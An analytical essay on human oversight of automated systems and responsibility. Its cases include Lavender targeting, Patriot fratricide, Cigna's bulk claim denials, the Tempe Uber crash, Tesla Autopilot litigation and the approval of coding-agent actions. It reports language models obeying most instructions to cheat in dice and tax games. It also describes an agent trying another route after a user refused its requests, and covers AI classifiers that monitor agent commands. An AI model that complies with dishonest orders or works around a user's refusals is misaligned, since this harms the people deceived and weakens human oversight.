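Ratings show only what people are willing and able to report. Psychologists can also infer a person's feeling of agency indirectly, from how she perceives time. She presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval between them. When people press the key voluntarily, the press and the tone seem closer together than they are. Researchers call this effect intentional binding, and they often treat a stronger effect as a sign that the person feels more strongly that she produced the tone.

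Patrick Haggard and colleagues described the effect in 2002 and found that it weakened as the delay between an action and its result grew from a quarter of a second to about two thirds of a second. Ten years later, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used a similar method with people supervising a simulated aircraft. As the autopilot took over more of the task, participants perceived a longer interval between their action and its result, which suggests they felt less that they had caused it.

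Some psychologists think the effect mainly reflects a belief that one event caused another, so it is an uncertain measure of agency. It also occurs only over very short delays. Researchers might use it to study a soundboard operator, whose clip starts almost as soon as she presses the key, but not an officer whose decision leads to a strike two days later. People can also feel control that they don't have. If an officer's "approve" and "reject" buttons both launched the strike, he would probably feel that he had caused it whichever one he pressed.

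### Vague instructions and cheating

If people feel less like the source of what a machine does, they may let it do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn the most by reporting a six every time.

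Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them:

- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".
- About 50% were honest when they trained the machine by picking one of three sets of example reports.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

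The results were nearly the same when participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain that a vague instruction lets a person profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. A person who turns the dial towards profit can tell himself that the machine found its own way to make money, but if he writes "if 2, report 6", he has specified the lie himself.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so the way they counted honesty can't fully explain them.

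The results are less alarming when people instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they now usually do. In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They classed about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than the human. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

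The larger difference was in how often people and language models obeyed. People followed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models followed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A human assistant who refuses a dishonest order is also a check on the person who gave it, and an organisation loses that check when it replaces the assistant with an obedient machine.

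A person who sets the dial to "profit" is less the author of the false reports than someone who writes the rules, but he is hardly less to blame, because he chose the goal knowing what the machine would probably do to reach it. He is like a commander who sends out a weapon with loose limits, and excusing him would reward him for keeping his instructions vague.

### Where public opinion and the law part

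In an American malpractice case, jurors decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. If they judge a radiologist more harshly because she overruled the software, she may have to pay damages. Public opinion therefore helps determine legal liability in these cases, though it doesn't show that she deserves the blame.

Public opinion does not decide who holds a copyright, and the legal tests differ noticeably from what people think. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports a study of 432 people, some of whom used an image generator to compete for prizes while others judged the pictures. They most often attributed authorship and copyright ownership to the user and to the artists whose work had trained the system. The U.S. Copyright Office does not accept prompts alone as authorship, and an artist does not become an author of a new picture merely because a system was trained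 on her earlier ones. Participants thought that making the pictures took creativity and effort, but the office asks how much control the user had over the result.

The postcard writers differed from the law in the opposite direction. They tended to think a generated text belonged to the AI, which can't own anything, and many signed it anyway. Under the rules on signatures, a court would hold a lawyer who did this responsible for every sentence, even if she didn't feel the text was hers.

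People also give weight to an artist's earlier work in a way copyright law does not. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two studies with 774 British participants, who gave an artist more credit, and saw her claim to authorship and commercial rights as stronger, if the image generator had been trained on her own paintings. Under the Copyright Office's approach, she would still have to show that she controlled what appears in the new picture, or that part of her earlier work is visible in it.

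## Records of supervised systems in use: targeting, insurance claims, cars and software agents

When a supervisor approves something harmful, outsiders have to piece together what she did from leaked documents, anonymous colleagues, court evidence or figures from the company that sells the system. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers tell the jurors what a radiologist saw and how often her software was wrong. The records of Israeli targeting in Gaza, where the most lives were at stake, are the weakest, and the best come from accidents that official investigators examined.

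### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes an Israeli military system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the article, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI in choosing targets.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that it was correct in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked anyone. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer called B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups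 have no women in their ranks, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

B. said a common mistake was to follow a militant's phone to a son, a brother or a stranger who now had it. Such a person is usually male too, so even ten minutes of listening to his voice would hardly have helped an officer catch the mistake.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of deaths. The number of errors could also be higher. B. said that on days with too few targets the army lowered the rating needed for a strike, which probably made mistakes more common.

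The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist, that Lavender is simply a database, and that analysts must examine every target independently. A longer account by the military (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target the analyst identifies, and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

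The military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts can be partly true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them at least partly consistent. But they contradict each other on whether the army stopped requiring officers to check the evidence.

Some of the evidence no longer depends on anonymous officers. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of a military data science centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said his staff chose the threshold but people "of flesh and blood" made the decisions. Although he was describing a 2021 operation, the lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military doesn't use AI to predict who is a terrorist. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a post on the military's website about the Gospel, a related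 system that marks buildings. Its stated goal was "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. Such a match is reassuring only if the analyst makes the identification independently.

Later work has added more legal argument than new evidence about the officers' checks. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on officials' statements, press reports, interviews and data the military had apparently put online by mistake. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Nobody outside the military appears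 to have tested the 10% error rate or timed the checks.

According to the military, the commander who approved a strike is responsible for it, not an officer like B. But the commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only if the target really is a militant. If the officers are right, nobody had checked this properly. The public record does not appear to link any named officer to a person Lavender wrongly marked.

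### Patriot batteries in 2003

Official inquiries produced much better evidence about the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another battery destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

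A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Unlike the battery crew in Singapore's example at the UN talks, this crew had some time to intervene and good reason to use it.

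In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the Patriot system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The board thought this approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriots in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

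Given those numbers, trusting the software was a poor policy. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was right 99.99% of the time might not realize this.

The published findings trace the deaths to software, training, procedures and faulty identification equipment rather than to one careless operator. The crews had learned their automation bias from the army. These records are stronger than those on Lavender because investigators could question the crews and examine the equipment, although the public has seen only summaries.

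### Cigna's doctors

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, a company doctor could reject the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected roughly 60,000 in a month.

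These figures come from internal company records, so they are better evidence than B.'s recollection of his 20 seconds. But an average of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor telling ProPublica that it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims at once. That is a fifth of a second each, so the doctor can't have considered them individually.

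Cigna replied that PXDX checks the codes on common, inexpensive procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It added that the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that the technology is simple matching rather than AI. Even if all of this is true, a patient whose claim is rejected would still get an unexpected bill.

A better argument for Cigna would be that applying a published list to a code requires no medical judgement from the doctor. That might justify letting software reject the claims openly in the company's name, but not telling patients that a doctor rejected them on medical grounds.

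Two Cigna members in California, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. The ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, would be unlawful. The case depends partly on whether a medical director who signs a batch of rejections has made any decision about them.

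A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to reject care as medically unnecessary, and bars AI tools from doing so. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

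Arizona's wording is more useful against bulk approval, since Cigna could have argued that its doctors were already making the decisions. But neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Many states already required medical directors to review patients' files before 2023, so a new duty to review may achieve little unless regulators inspect the records. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves.

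### How much attention each item could get

Dopke's month shows why the number of items matters as well as the seconds spent on each. Her 60,000 rejections over 21 working days come to about 2,860 a day. At the company's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, they would have taken her 57 minutes a day. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, she could have given each claim ten seconds.

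B. said only that he did "dozens" of targets a day. The comparison below assumes 60.

| | Cigna doctor | Officer using Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | About 2,860 | 60 (assumed) |
| Reported time on each | 1.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time per day | 57 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Most time available for each in eight hours | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |

Dopke could not have made 2,860 medical decisions a day, however conscientious she was. If a proper review takes five minutes, her 60,000 claims that month needed 5,000 hours of work, or about 30 full-time doctors. Better training or a sterner warning about automation bias would have made almost no difference.

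The officer's problem was different. He may have had other duties, but 60 targets a day would not by themselves have limited him to 20 seconds each. By his account, he took 20 seconds because the army asked him to check only whether the target was a man. To make his supervision real, the army would have had to ask him to examine the intelligence and judge whether the target was a militant. If that took an hour per person, he could have checked eight people in an eight-hour day, and the army would have had far fewer targets.

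The last row of the table gives the most attention the doctor could have paid, which may be more than the doctor actually paid. But if that limit is ten seconds, the quality of the doctor's thinking makes little difference.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop, sitting behind the wheel ready to take over.

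The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

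They criticized Uber almost as strongly. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each test car and had no adequate way to counter the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Managers could have reviewed video of their drivers but rarely did.

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

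Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. She had working brakes, several seconds to react and an explicit duty to watch the road, so she could fairly bear some of the blame. But she was the only person convicted of a crime, even though her employer had designed a job in which inattention was likely and then hardly checked for it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided the blame more evenly in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

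Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla blamed him alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for.

The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

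Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court to vacate the verdict, objecting that it would impose a duty to build in safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

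The foundation's argument is weaker than it sounds, because one party's greater share of the fault doesn't excuse the other's conduct. If Tesla knew that drivers would stop watching and could have prevented it cheaply, it may deserve punishment even though McGee should have left his phone on the floor. It is harder to say whether the evidence supports a penalty as large as $200 million. The appeal judges could reduce the award without changing how fault was divided.

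### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

British law will settle in advance much of who is responsible for a self-driving car's driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence through the way it drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for its driving. Under a 2018 Act, civil claims go first to the car's insurer.

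The user's immunity lasts until the car has asked her to take over (a "transition demand") and a set period has run out. She must therefore stay awake and fit to drive, and must notice the demand, but she needn't look for hazards. If a child runs into the road before any demand, the user is not to blame for failing to brake. Once the period is over, she has a driver's usual duties, whether or not she has touched the wheel.

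Vasquez had to notice the danger and decide for herself to intervene. A user-in-charge has to respond to an alarm, which is much easier, but only if the car gives enough warning. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping allows at least ten seconds before the car starts an emergency manoeuvre, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed up to 26 seconds. The British rules therefore also require the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't take over.

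The immunity would not have helped McGee, because it covers only authorised self-driving cars and a system like Autopilot needs constant supervision. It is also largely untested, as the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Its main merit is that it matches the duty to what a person in that seat can realistically do. The danger is that a driver may misunderstand which kind of car she is in.

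### Approving a software agent's requests

The most detailed figures on human approval come from coding agents, AI systems that write code. An agent may need to run commands, delete files or send data over the internet, and until recently the usual safeguard was to ask the user first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

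As with the targeting officer, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher rate than Anthropic's users, but it rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

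Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The people caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human would have raised the total to 943.

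Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers, like most participants in such experiments, had little to lose. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous. On 52 subtler cases from real work inside the company, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier could be worse for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

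Developers' descriptions of their own habits support the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The sample was not random and people may not report their habits accurately, but few would overstate how careless they are.

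Part of the problem is that a request usually shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that refusing may not work either. One developer refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. He could not tell whether it was still within the limit he had meant to set.

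Both companies responded by asking people less often. OpenAI introduced its reviewer, a separate AI agent, in April 2026. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within a restricted area and need no approval. Previously, the user would have had to judge the other 720. Now the reviewer approves 713 of them, and three reach the user. Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, though it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

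These users were in the loop and are now mostly on the loop. According to Anthropic's figures, this makes them safer, but it also weakens the case for calling any particular command theirs. A developer who clicked "approve" on a deletion can hardly deny having permitted it, even if he didn't understand it. A developer who only set the task has authorised a goal and a general arrangement, much like a commander who launches a weapon within limits.

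People do seem to supervise plans properly. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests for permission, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Plans are written in ordinary language, come up less often and describe what the user cares about. A user who sends a plan back for changes also shapes the result, which makes him more of an author than approving commands one at a time would.

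### Cases that never come to light

Leaks usually come from people troubled by what they saw, and lawsuits from people who were harmed. An analyst who spends three hours on a target and removes an innocent man from the list is unlikely to be the subject of an exposé. These records can therefore show that nominal supervision occurs, sometimes on a huge scale, but not how common it is among supervisors in general.

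Litigation also selects cases through settlement. Tesla had to show its evidence to a jury because the plaintiffs went to trial. Companies settle many other claims, and the public then learns little about what the supervisor saw or what the company knew.

Appeals against insurers show how little one can infer about error rates from the cases that come to light. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans mainly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reports. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 16% of refusals were wrong. But the share could be as high as 96%, because nobody re-examined the four in five refusals that patients didn't appeal.

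The range is even wider for most insured people, because customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, we could infer almost nothing from them about the other denials.

An insurer could estimate how often its denials are wrong by having independent doctors re-examine 500 of them, chosen at random, with the full files and no knowledge of the original decision. If the doctors disagreed with 100, the error rate would be 20%, give or take four percentage points, whether or not any of those patients had complained.
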